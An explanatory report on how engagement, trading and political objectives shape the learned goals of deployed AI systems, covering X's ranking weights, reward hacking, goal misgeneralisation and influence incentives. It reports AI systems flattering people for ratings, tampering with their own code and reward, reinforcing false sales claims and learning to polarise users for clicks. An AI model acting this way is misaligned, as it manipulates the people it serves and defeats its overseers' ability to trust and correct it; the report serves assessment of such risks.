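# How engagement, trading and political objectives shape the goals of deployed AI systems

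## What has to be judged: objectives, rewards and learned goals

Some AI systems earn their owners money, votes or prestige through what people do next. A social media feed makes money while people keep scrolling. A trading system profits from other traders' purchases and sales. A program that writes campaign messages succeeds when it persuades voters, and one that forecasts elections succeeds when its probabilities match what voters do. Engineers improve such systems by training them. The program produces outputs, the engineers measure the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program to make good results more common.

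Training a system to raise a measured number can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside. The system may raise the number by doing something its owners never wanted, or continue a behaviour after the number has started to fall. Someone then has to judge whether the system has learned an aim that nobody gave it, and what to change.

### What earns each system its reward

Ranked feeds and chatbots hold people's attention. A ranked feed chooses which of a platform's posts a person sees and in what order. X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code, so its For You timeline is a good example. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the service gathers candidate posts, ranks them, filters out those that are stale, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements.

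The ranking stage decides most of what people see. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the 2023 version worked. A small model narrowed down roughly 1,500 candidate posts, and a large neural network predicted how likely the user was to reply to, repost or like each remaining post. A formula then multiplied each probability by a weight and added them up. The weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the reply weight was cut to 5.0.

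Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. Under the old weights, the first post scores higher, 0.32 to 0.22. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the second scores higher, 0.175 to 0.15, even though the network's predictions haven't changed. Li and Gao likewise treat predicting reactions as a forecasting task and deciding what each reaction is worth as a judgement by the platform.

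Instagram's feed also uses a weighted sum of engagement predictions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, add that Meta tunes the weights through live experiments against a few "north-star" metrics. But Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, quoted in *Recommended Selves* (2026), say that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Full ranking formulas usually include other estimates, such as how likely a post is to be clickbait or to come from a fake account.

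Chatbot makers commonly train on ratings, or on people's choices between two answers, and may watch how often users return.

A trading system's reward is profit, usually after costs and often with some deduction for risk. Its orders move the prices at which it trades, so its results depend partly on how other people react, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

Political AI systems are either forecasters or persuaders. A forecaster's score measures accuracy, so giving the eventual winner a 70% chance scores higher than giving it 40%. A persuader receives its reward when someone buys something, votes or changes a belief.

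### How training turns a reward into behaviour

Training changes the system's *policy*, the rule that maps its inputs to its actions. Three methods account for most training.

In supervised training on logged outcomes, engineers adjust a model until its predictions fit a record of what people did. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex Music's recommender Sona, for example, reads a listener's logged engagement events in the order they happened and learns partly by predicting what comes next. On smart speakers, it replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking models behind them, and raised key engagement metrics in a live test.

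A model trained this way is rewarded only for guessing right, so it gains nothing by changing the listener. But earlier recommendations helped to produce the log, and the people who tune the weights or choose which version to ship go by live results. That outer loop favours whatever changes people's behaviour, even if no single model in the system is ever rewarded for changing it.

Reinforcement learning works from consequences directly. The system acts, a reward comes back, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. A widely used variant for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at one task. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the recipe: sample a group of $G$ answers to the same question, give each a reward $r_i$, and compute each answer's advantage over its peers,

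$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits each step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

Suppose a model writes four sales messages and one of them makes the sale. If the reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, the successful message has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If two messages had sold, each would have had an advantage of only +1. Training therefore reinforces rare successes more strongly. This is useful in mathematics, where, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the hardest problems, on which few attempts succeed, can supply a strong training signal. It is more worrying in sales, because the formula contains no term for how the message sold.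 If the only successful message made a false claim about battery life, training makes that claim more likely along with the rest of the message. A reward like this one, which depends only on the result and not on how it was achieved, is called an outcome-only reward.

Rejection fine-tuning is simpler. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a language model write two pitches for the same product, each with some reasoning before it. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, commented on the pitches and chose between them. The researchers kept the majority's choice with its reasoning, discarded the other, and trained the model to make the kept text more probable. This last step is ordinary supervised training, so all the pressure towards persuasion comes from selecting which examples to keep.

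In another version, El and Zou's model also learned to predict what each customer thought of the pitches. This trains an explicit *human model*, the part of a system that predicts what people will believe, choose or do.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

The *objective* is the quantity the builders set out to raise, such as watch time, profit, vote share or forecast accuracy. The *reward* is the number the training process gives the system for its outputs. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the builders really want. Likes, for instance, are a proxy for enjoyment, and an imperfect one even when nobody is gaming them. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer would like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

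A *learned goal* is an outcome that the trained system pursues by different means in different situations. Builders write down the objective and the reward but not the learned goal, so an assessor has to infer it from the system's behavior or from the network's internal workings.

*Reward hacking*, which some researchers call specification gaming, means scoring well on the reward in a way the designers did not want. A common example is a chatbot that flatters people because flattery brings better ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which models trained where they could hack the reward in minor ways, such as by flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and alter their reward.

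*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It shows that, across all possible policies, a pair of reward functions meets this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning it does not distinguish between behaviours. An assessor therefore learns little from hearing that a proxy *could* be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for an automated car. For a feed, chronological order is a natural base policy.

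*Goal misgeneralisation* means behaving well in training but pursuing a different aim in new situations. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run past enemies and obstacles to a coin in the video game CoinRun. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but in every training level, going right also led to the coin.

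Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since a system that has lost this capability has merely broken. Its behaviour must also fit some other task well, but it need not have an inner representation of a goal or any "desire" to pursue one. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it also includes some fixed habits, which call for different treatment from the flexible pursuit of a goal.

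### Three explanations of an angry feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed 806 users in February 2023 with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. The pattern continued after Twitter became X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users, whose For You feeds were more likely to amplify posts at odds with their own values.

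Suppose an assessor finds a feed like this. What has happened inside it?

The simplest explanation is that the objective was wrong and the system does what its builders told it to do. Angry posts draw replies, and predicted replies raise a post's score. If this is right, the predictions should be accurate, so that about 8% of posts with a predicted 8% chance of a reply get one. Engagement should be higher than under chronological order. Outrage should also fall as soon as the builders change what the score counts, without any retraining. Milli and colleagues tested something close to this by re-ranking the tweets they had collected according to what users said they wanted. This reduced the angry, partisan and hostile material, but it may have shown people more of what they already believed.

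The remedy is to change the objective, because more training data would only make the system better at pursuing the wrong one. Adjusting the weights may not be enough. In Li and Gao's simulation of X, new weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts, or increased it. A rule that held posts back until the model predicted thoughtful responses did reduce it. That result concerns misinformation in a simulator, so it is only suggestive for outrage on a live platform.

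A learned goal is a stranger explanation and needs stronger evidence. A feed might be trained by reinforcement learning on whole sessions, at a time when angry users nearly always stayed longer. "Keep people angry" and "keep people here" would then have earned the same reward. To tell which goal the system learned, the assessor has to find or simulate users who leave when they get angry. If it had learned to keep people here, it would calm those users' feeds. If it had learned to keep people angry, it would continue to do so while its reward fell, and if someone blocked political posts, it would switch to quarrels about football. Shah and colleagues saw an agent keep its skill while its reward fell in a simpler setting. The agent had learned a route by following an expert, and when they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong route, it followed the guide, still avoiding obstacles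 as the penalties accumulated.

Correcting the reward may not help here, because the reward did not cause the problem. The system needs training situations in which the two aims require different behaviour. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers had scattered the target over quite a large area. General improvements to a system can even make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans ahead, which can plan more competently towards the wrong goal when it has a better model of the world.

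The ranker may also have no goal at all. It may have learned only that capital letters, or posts from a certain hundred accounts, go with high scores, and it keeps promoting them after the connection has gone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A ranker acting from habit does not adapt, so if the hundred accounts are blocked, it does not find a substitute for them. Retraining on fresh data, deleting an input or adding a simple filter will fix the habit. The filter would fail against a learned goal, because the system would find another way to pursue it.

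When a system finds no substitute, these tests can't show whether it has no goal or has one that it lacks the ability to pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem and, in response, also examines whether the network's internal activity encodes beliefs about the surroundings and multi-step plans. The agents in that work move around grids, a setting very different from a commercial feed. For now, an assessor should separately check that a system is capable of a behaviour before treating the absence of that behaviour as evidence that it has no goal.

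Which explanation is more likely depends on the system. Instagram's feed calculates its final score with a formula that people wrote, using forecasts from models, so a wrong objective is the first thing to suspect. A learned goal is much more likely in a persuader or chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on results. A system can also have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that builders can specify a goal badly and the system can then generalise badly from it.

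### The order of work

An assessor should first establish what the training process rewards, because code, weights and documents often show this without an experiment. The next step is to check whether the system can raise its reward by changing people, which is called an influence incentive. A chatbot with millions of users has far more scope for this than a forecaster whose forecasts nobody sees. The assessor should then study what the system does, using the reward and the incentive to decide which behaviours to look for and what to compare them with. After that, the assessor should check whether bad behaviour has spread beyond the task, as it does in emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow makes a model behave badly more widely. The assessor should wait until the end to choose what to alter, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence. For example, if every angry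 post is removed from the feed, the problem will seem fixed for a while whether it came from a wrong objective, a learned goal or a habit.

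## Checking whether the system gains by changing people

A recommender rewarded for predicting clicks correctly can increase its reward by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases where an algorithm's outputs change the data it later receives. Individual users may change, as when a reader who has seen ten crime stories wants an eleventh. The user base may also change, because people with mixed tastes get bored and leave, and those who stay are more predictable.

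Some of these shifts are welcome. A car's collision alarm makes its own predictions wrong by getting drivers to brake, as its makers intended. The worry is about systems that gain from changes their owners never wanted.

An influence incentive exists only when all three of these conditions hold. The system's actions must be able to alter a person's state, which includes beliefs, tastes, moods, habits and whether the person still uses the service. That state must affect the reward the system receives later. And training must credit the earlier action with the later reward. A published election forecast meets the first condition if it changes how people vote, an effect called performative prediction. The third condition is the easiest to overlook because it depends on how engineers train the system, which users never see. It depends mostly on the *horizon*, which is how far into the future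 an action's consequences count towards its reward.

### When it pays to change a reader

Suppose a news app shows a reader one article today and one tomorrow. The reader clicks a careful article with probability 0.5 and a sensational one with probability 0.4. But one sensational article gives the reader a taste for them, and the chance of a click on the next one rises to 0.7. Let $g$ be the weight that training puts on tomorrow's click. Two careful articles earn $0.5 + 0.5g$ and two sensational ones earn $0.4 + 0.7g$. Changing the reader pays when

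$$0.4 + 0.7g > 0.5 + 0.5g, \quad \text{that is, when } g > 0.5.$$

At $g = 0$ the best policy is to show careful articles. With the same reader and articles at $g = 0.9$, the sensational pair earns 1.03 and the careful pair 0.95, so the best policy is to change the reader.

The app is more likely to gain from changing the reader over a longer horizon. If the new taste lasts, the app loses 0.1 of a click once and gains 0.2 every day afterwards. With no end date and each day weighted $g$ times as much as the day before, the later gains add up to $0.2g/(1-g)$, which exceeds the initial loss when $g$ is greater than one third.

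In the example, a system that considers only immediate reward will still show sensational articles to a reader who already has the taste for them, because they earn 0.7 rather than 0.5. A feed full of sensational articles therefore doesn't show that the feed created the demand. Better evidence is a system that gives up immediate reward by showing a new reader the 0.4 article when it could have shown the 0.5 one. Systems that are still learning also try unpromising options, so the assessor should check whether the system still gives up reward after training has finished.

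### Drawing the causes

Real systems are more complicated, so it helps to draw them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what training rewards, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the node it starts from affects the node it points to.

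Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on some variable $X$, such as a reader's opinions, if for every optimal policy there is a decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{pa}].$$

Here $U$ is the utility and $\text{pa}$ is what the system observes before choosing. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would follow if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it, while the system's actual decision stayed the same. For the news app, we imagine that the reader sees today's article but holds the opinions that some other article would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system can gain by changing the reader's opinions.

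A causal diagram can show whether a system might gain by changing people, without any calculation. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to change $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In their content recommendation example, the posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to change them. The user's *original* opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow runs to them from the posts, so the system has no incentive to change those. One way to break the path is to reward clicks predicted from a separate model of the user's original tastes.

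The choice of utility nodes sets the time horizon. If training rewards only today's click, tomorrow's click is not a utility node, so the path through the reader's taste does not reach a utility node.

If the diagram is right, a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. A path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. At $g = 0.3$, the news app's diagram has a path through the reader's taste, yet the best policy doesn't change that taste. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what affects what. Whether articles change tastes is an empirical question. An assessor who doesn't know the answer should draw the arrow, because omitting it could rule out the incentive without evidence.

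### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether ordinary training finds such a path. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. The five simulated users included a "strong left" user, who started with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and 0.1 for each of the other two types, and a centrist, who started with a 0.4 chance of clicking a centrist article and 0.2 for each of the other two types.

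The researchers then added a rule that whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, that user became more likely, on average, to click articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender received only the number of articles it had recommended from each source and the number the user had clicked. It had no access to the rule or to the users' opinions.

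Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their system by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They set the discount factor to 0.999, so the thirtieth click counted for about 97% as much as the first.

The trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles on left-wing users. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the users now liked more than before. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right reversed, and did much the same with partisan users who were not part of its training.

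A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Showing the strong-left user seven or eight right-wing articles in the second quarter loses about 2.3 clicks. If those articles move the user up to the 0.75 limit, the remaining fifteen recommendations gain about 5.3 clicks.

Centrist users serve as a control. The polarising rule didn't apply to them, and the recommender recommended what they liked, so it wasn't pushing users to one side by default.

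Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its reward by changing users' preferences, and *exploited* if the system's policy differs in any situation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. An assessor can't remove that effect on a live platform, but with a good simulator they can switch it off, retrain the system and compare the two policies. Inspecting the code that computes the reward won't reveal the problem, because that code counts every click correctly.

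Kasirzadeh and Evans compare their trained recommender with a crude one that also polarised people, so the comparison doesn't show how well a recommender would score if it never polarised anyone. The crude recommender chose sources at random for the first ten articles, which included more than three from the opposing side on average, and then stuck with the most successful source. Its total score was similar to the trained recommender's. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept arriving at the polarising policy when, in their view, a safer one would have scored about as well.

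The researchers also invented their simulated readers' psychology. Their experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning with a long horizon will find and use a way to gain by changing readers if one exists. It provides very little evidence about whether one exists with real readers, or how strong its effect would be. Their form of Q-learning is also proven to approach the best policy, a guarantee that the neural-network versions used in industry lack.

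### How an outer loop restores the horizon

An obvious precaution is to shorten the horizon by training the system with a reward for only the immediate click on each recommendation. The system should then gain nothing by changing readers so that they click more later.

Krueger and colleagues found that using a short horizon as a precaution can fail. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. A short horizon only hides the incentive, and a change in the training method can reveal it again.

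In one of the very simple tests for this, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should defect every time. Cooperation is the warning sign, because it means accepting less now for a better position later, as showing the first sensational article does.

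Agents with ordinary training passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems in which many agents learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many agents then cooperated, especially in large populations and with short intervals between selections. Although no agent was trained to increase its future rewards, those that had cooperated in the previous round were scoring better when the procedure selected agents, so it copied them.

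The same thing happened in a pure prediction task. The system had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so the most accurate guess was zero for both. A guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round and therefore easier to predict. With the outer loop, predictors learned to make this less accurate guess.

A discount factor of zero doesn't prove that a system has a short horizon, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero and no selection kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it was often cooperating when it received the benefit of having cooperated before, and it credited that benefit to its current action instead of the earlier one.

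Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Selection among 20 recommenders produced more accurate predictions, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the user base narrowed sooner. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection was associated with more drift only above 60% accuracy, and with less drift below that level. An early version of a product with low accuracy could therefore pass a test for drift that a more accurate successor would fail.

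Commercial platforms also have outer loops. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that repeated retraining and tuning could push even short-horizon systems towards long-term manipulation. In the two-day example, suppose a company gives one group of readers a careful version of the app and another group a sensational version, then counts clicks over both days. The careful version gets 1.0 clicks per reader and the sensational one gets 1.1, so the company ships the sensational version, which has the same effect as setting $g$ to 1. The assessor should therefore ask how long the company's live tests run and which metric it uses to choose between versions.

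Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between environments so that none benefits from the changes it made earlier. If the two groups of readers trade versions overnight, the sensational version meets fresh readers on both days and gets 0.8 clicks. The careful version still gets 1.0, assuming that a taste for sensation doesn't put readers off careful articles. Context swapping removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests, although up to 20% remained in some settings. It didn't work well in the news simulation, so a platform that uses it still needs checking.

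### Which influence counts as manipulation

An influence incentive is not always a fault. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program is useful only if it changes what pupils believe. The path test flags every system that teaches people, as well as every system that swindles them.

Carroll and colleagues separate them by describing manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if it behaves as if it were planning for its effect on the person, without claiming that it has a mind. One possible test, adapted from Kenton and colleagues' account of agents, is for the assessor to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour shifts to keep up the influence. The polarising recommender would probably count as having intent, since its strategy changed with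 the user's politics and disappeared when the user was a centrist.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If they know, the system is persuading them if they agree and coercing them if they don't. Covertness is hard to measure by asking users, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself encourages them to say yes.

People's views change even without an algorithm, so showing that a system harmed people requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The comparison could be with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and choosing one involves judging which changes in a person are acceptable.

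Checking facts won't settle the question either, because someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition of manipulation in 2023. An assessor doesn't need to supply one, and it is more useful to report incentive, intent, covertness and harm separately, because they require different evidence. Documents and code can establish an incentive, while establishing intent takes experiments and assessing harm requires a stated baseline.

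### Whether to keep models of people out

A system that can predict people can manipulate them much more easily. In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant therefore urged researchers to put more work into safe systems that don't model people. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, but their arguments also apply to narrower products.

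They argue first that a system designed to model people is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. A system with an accurate model of people has what it needs to predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss, so a small bug could do a lot of damage. If a programmer reverses the sign of the objective in a puzzle-solving system, it solves puzzles badly, but the same mistake in a system with a detailed model of human wishes could be far worse.

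Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that audits are less reliable when a system models people. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and the plans look excellent to experts. If the system knows nothing about people, the design is probably good. If it has learned what people approve of, the plans may look good because they were designed to satisfy the experts, who are then no longer an independent check. Their comparison is to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rejecting designs that look bad will eventually select one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this outer-loop pressure to be weaker.

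The essay acknowledges that useful tasks are hard to specify without reference to what people want, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them.

In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah of DeepMind raised a different objection. He argued that good oversight includes feedback on how a system reasons as well as on its results. A system trained on such feedback will learn about the people who give it, so a ban on human models would also rule out a safeguard that might be very valuable. Shah thought the task matters more than the source of feedback. He guessed, using invented numbers, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a sales system. He did agree that it is worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from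 sales and marketing.

Garrabrant made the idea of closeness more precise. He worried that an overseer inspecting a system's internals couldn't tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them. He was less worried that the system might slide from one into the other. Shah was more hopeful about oversight, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

What a system knows about people may matter. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that picks one video a day from 1,000 and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video had five features, such as genre, that could match the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that could match the user's weaknesses. The chance of a complete viewing was $e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$, where $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_p$ are the video's distances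 from the user's preferences and weaknesses, respectively. The user's benefit from watching was $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, where zero is the value of whatever else they might have done.

A system that knew everything about the user got videos watched about 77% of the time but left users worse off (about −2.4). A system that always chose the video the user would most prefer got videos watched about 46% of the time and left users better off (about +3). Among the systems that aimed to get videos watched, the one that initially knew only users' preferences harmed users least.

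Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their set-up nearly guarantees this result, because both kinds of feature affect viewing equally but only preferences affect the user's benefit. The results over time are more informative. The system that started out knowing users' preferences gradually learned their weaknesses from viewing records, and users' benefit fell towards its level under the fully informed system. Withholding the information only delayed users' loss, while changing the system's objective turned it into a gain.

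Each of these systems picked the video that users were most likely to watch that day. They used weaknesses that users already had, so they didn't have to change anyone. A system can therefore pass every check for long-horizon influence and still leave people worse off.

### Language models already model people

Developers of language models can't follow Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to leave out the human model. The training text consists largely of people arguing, advertising, confessing and lying, and knowing something about what the writers believed and wanted would help to predict it. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that language models infer these beliefs and wants, and also cite researchers who dispute it. If the evidence is right, the human model's closeness to manipulation is a reason for care with later training rather than for leaving the human model out, because a model that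 can already guess what worries a customer needs less training on a reward for sales to learn to manipulate them. Garrabrant's point about internals also applies. An honest answer and a misleading one may both depend on an accurate estimate of what the customer believes, so finding that estimate inside the network doesn't show which kind of answer the model is giving.

The argument about audits is stronger. A persuasive model's outputs tend to look good to human reviewers, and a second language model trained on similar text is hardly an independent check. Assessors need measures that don't depend on how a message reads, such as whether the battery lasts as long as advertised or how many customers return the product.

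Shah's objection is strongest for the systems an assessor is likely to meet. A model that sells, campaigns or keeps people chatting has to deal with people whatever form its feedback takes. Shah roughly estimates that giving up human oversight of such a model would remove hardly any of its knowledge about people.

Gorman and Armstrong would prefer a system to learn people's values first and their weaknesses later or never. That isn't possible either, because the same novels and advertisements contain both, and Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation in text is often too subtle to filter out.

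A language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitation even when its training gives it no incentive to influence people. Learning to predict a fixed body of text creates no such incentive, and neither does training a recommender on old logs. Finding no incentive is therefore weaker evidence against manipulation in a language model than in a simple recommender, so the assessor has to test the model's behaviour directly.

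Training on people's reactions then gives the system an incentive to change them. Suppose a company rewards a sales chatbot once, at the end of a ten-message conversation. Training credits all ten messages with the sale, including an opening message that only made the customer anxious, so the horizon is the whole conversation. The company could shorten the horizon by scoring each message separately, but choosing between versions of the chatbot by their monthly sales would extend it to a month.

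## Judging a feed ranked for engagement

A ranked feed is easier to analyze than a chatbot because it works in stages, some of them written by hand. X's For You feed is a well-documented case. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that the company released new code for the feed in January 2026 but withheld the weights in the ranking formula "for security reasons". Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published the working weights on 13 August. In that version, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it.

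### How a post reaches the screen

X (2026) describes each stage in the notes published with its May release. When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the person follows. It finds the others by turning the person's characteristics and history into a list of numbers, doing the same for every post, and searching for the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked.

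The remaining candidates go to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. It reads the person's recent engagements (the last 128, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*) and estimates how likely the person is to react to each candidate in various ways. X's notes list fifteen reactions, from liking the post or following its author to muting or reporting them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, puts the number at about sixty. The post's score is

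$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight X gives it. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts those from outside the person's network, and takes the highest scorers.

X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so engineers don't program the transformer to treat anger or capital letters as important. It learns from users' past reactions, but people still choose how much weight each kind of reaction gets in the ranking.

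This design gives the transformer little opportunity to learn a goal. It scores each candidate without seeing the others, so it can't arrange a sequence of posts. X's notes also don't mention reinforcement learning or a reward for later app use, and the polarising recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation depended on both. To promote one kind of post more than people's reactions justify, X's transformer would have to overstate how likely people are to react to it, and anyone with the logs could check for that.

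People's later use of the platform can still shape the feed through A/B tests, which are live comparisons between versions. Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter tests in which the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer than a chronological one.

Some newer systems, such as Yandex's Sona, have fewer separate stages, so an assessor has fewer places to look for the source of a problem.

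### How much the weights can do alone

A feed might have two posts to rank: a holiday photo with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and a complaint about a politician with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to 0.10. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the complaint ranks higher, with a score of 0.64 to 0.20.

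With a like worth 1 and a reply worth $w$, the complaint wins when

$$0.04 + 0.06w > 0.10 + 0.01w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 1.2.$$

A company could fill its feed with arguments overnight by raising the weight $w$ from 1 to 10. The network would still make the same predictions as before, although an outsider might think the system had learned to start quarrels. Lowering the weight again would bring back the holiday photos.

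The tenfold ratio is realistic. X's August 2026 weights were 5.0 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and in 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The complaint ranks higher with either ratio.

Rare reactions can matter just as much. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick gives a weight of −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so a predicted 1% chance of a "not interested" cancels a predicted 79% chance of a like. In the tenfold example, that 1% chance would lower the complaint's score by about 0.79, and the photo would win by 0.20 to −0.15. Mick's figures are one user's reading of the code, so an assessor should check them against the repository. He also reports that X changed this weight four times after August, when it was −43.2, so studies of the feed done a few months apart may be examining different objectives.

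Adjusting the weights can't fix everything, because the score is a sum, so any reaction can replace any other. If a reply is worth ten likes, a post with a 0.20 chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores the same as the holiday photo. Li and Gao call this *engagement fungibility*. They compared posts from the 2024 US election that drew the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% with posts linking to high-credibility ones. Low-credibility posts therefore gain more when likes and reposts can make up for missing replies.

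The formula has a single term for replies, so it doesn't distinguish insults from thoughtful responses. Li and Gao are therefore generous in treating replies as a sign of thought. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its code includes a rule that predicted replies to those posts don't count, though he couldn't confirm that the rule was active.

### What experiments on real users found

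The field evidence is clearest about what feeds show people. Milli and colleagues asked their 806 users to rate the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts each user followed, mixed in random order. The ranked tweets were angrier, and they were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

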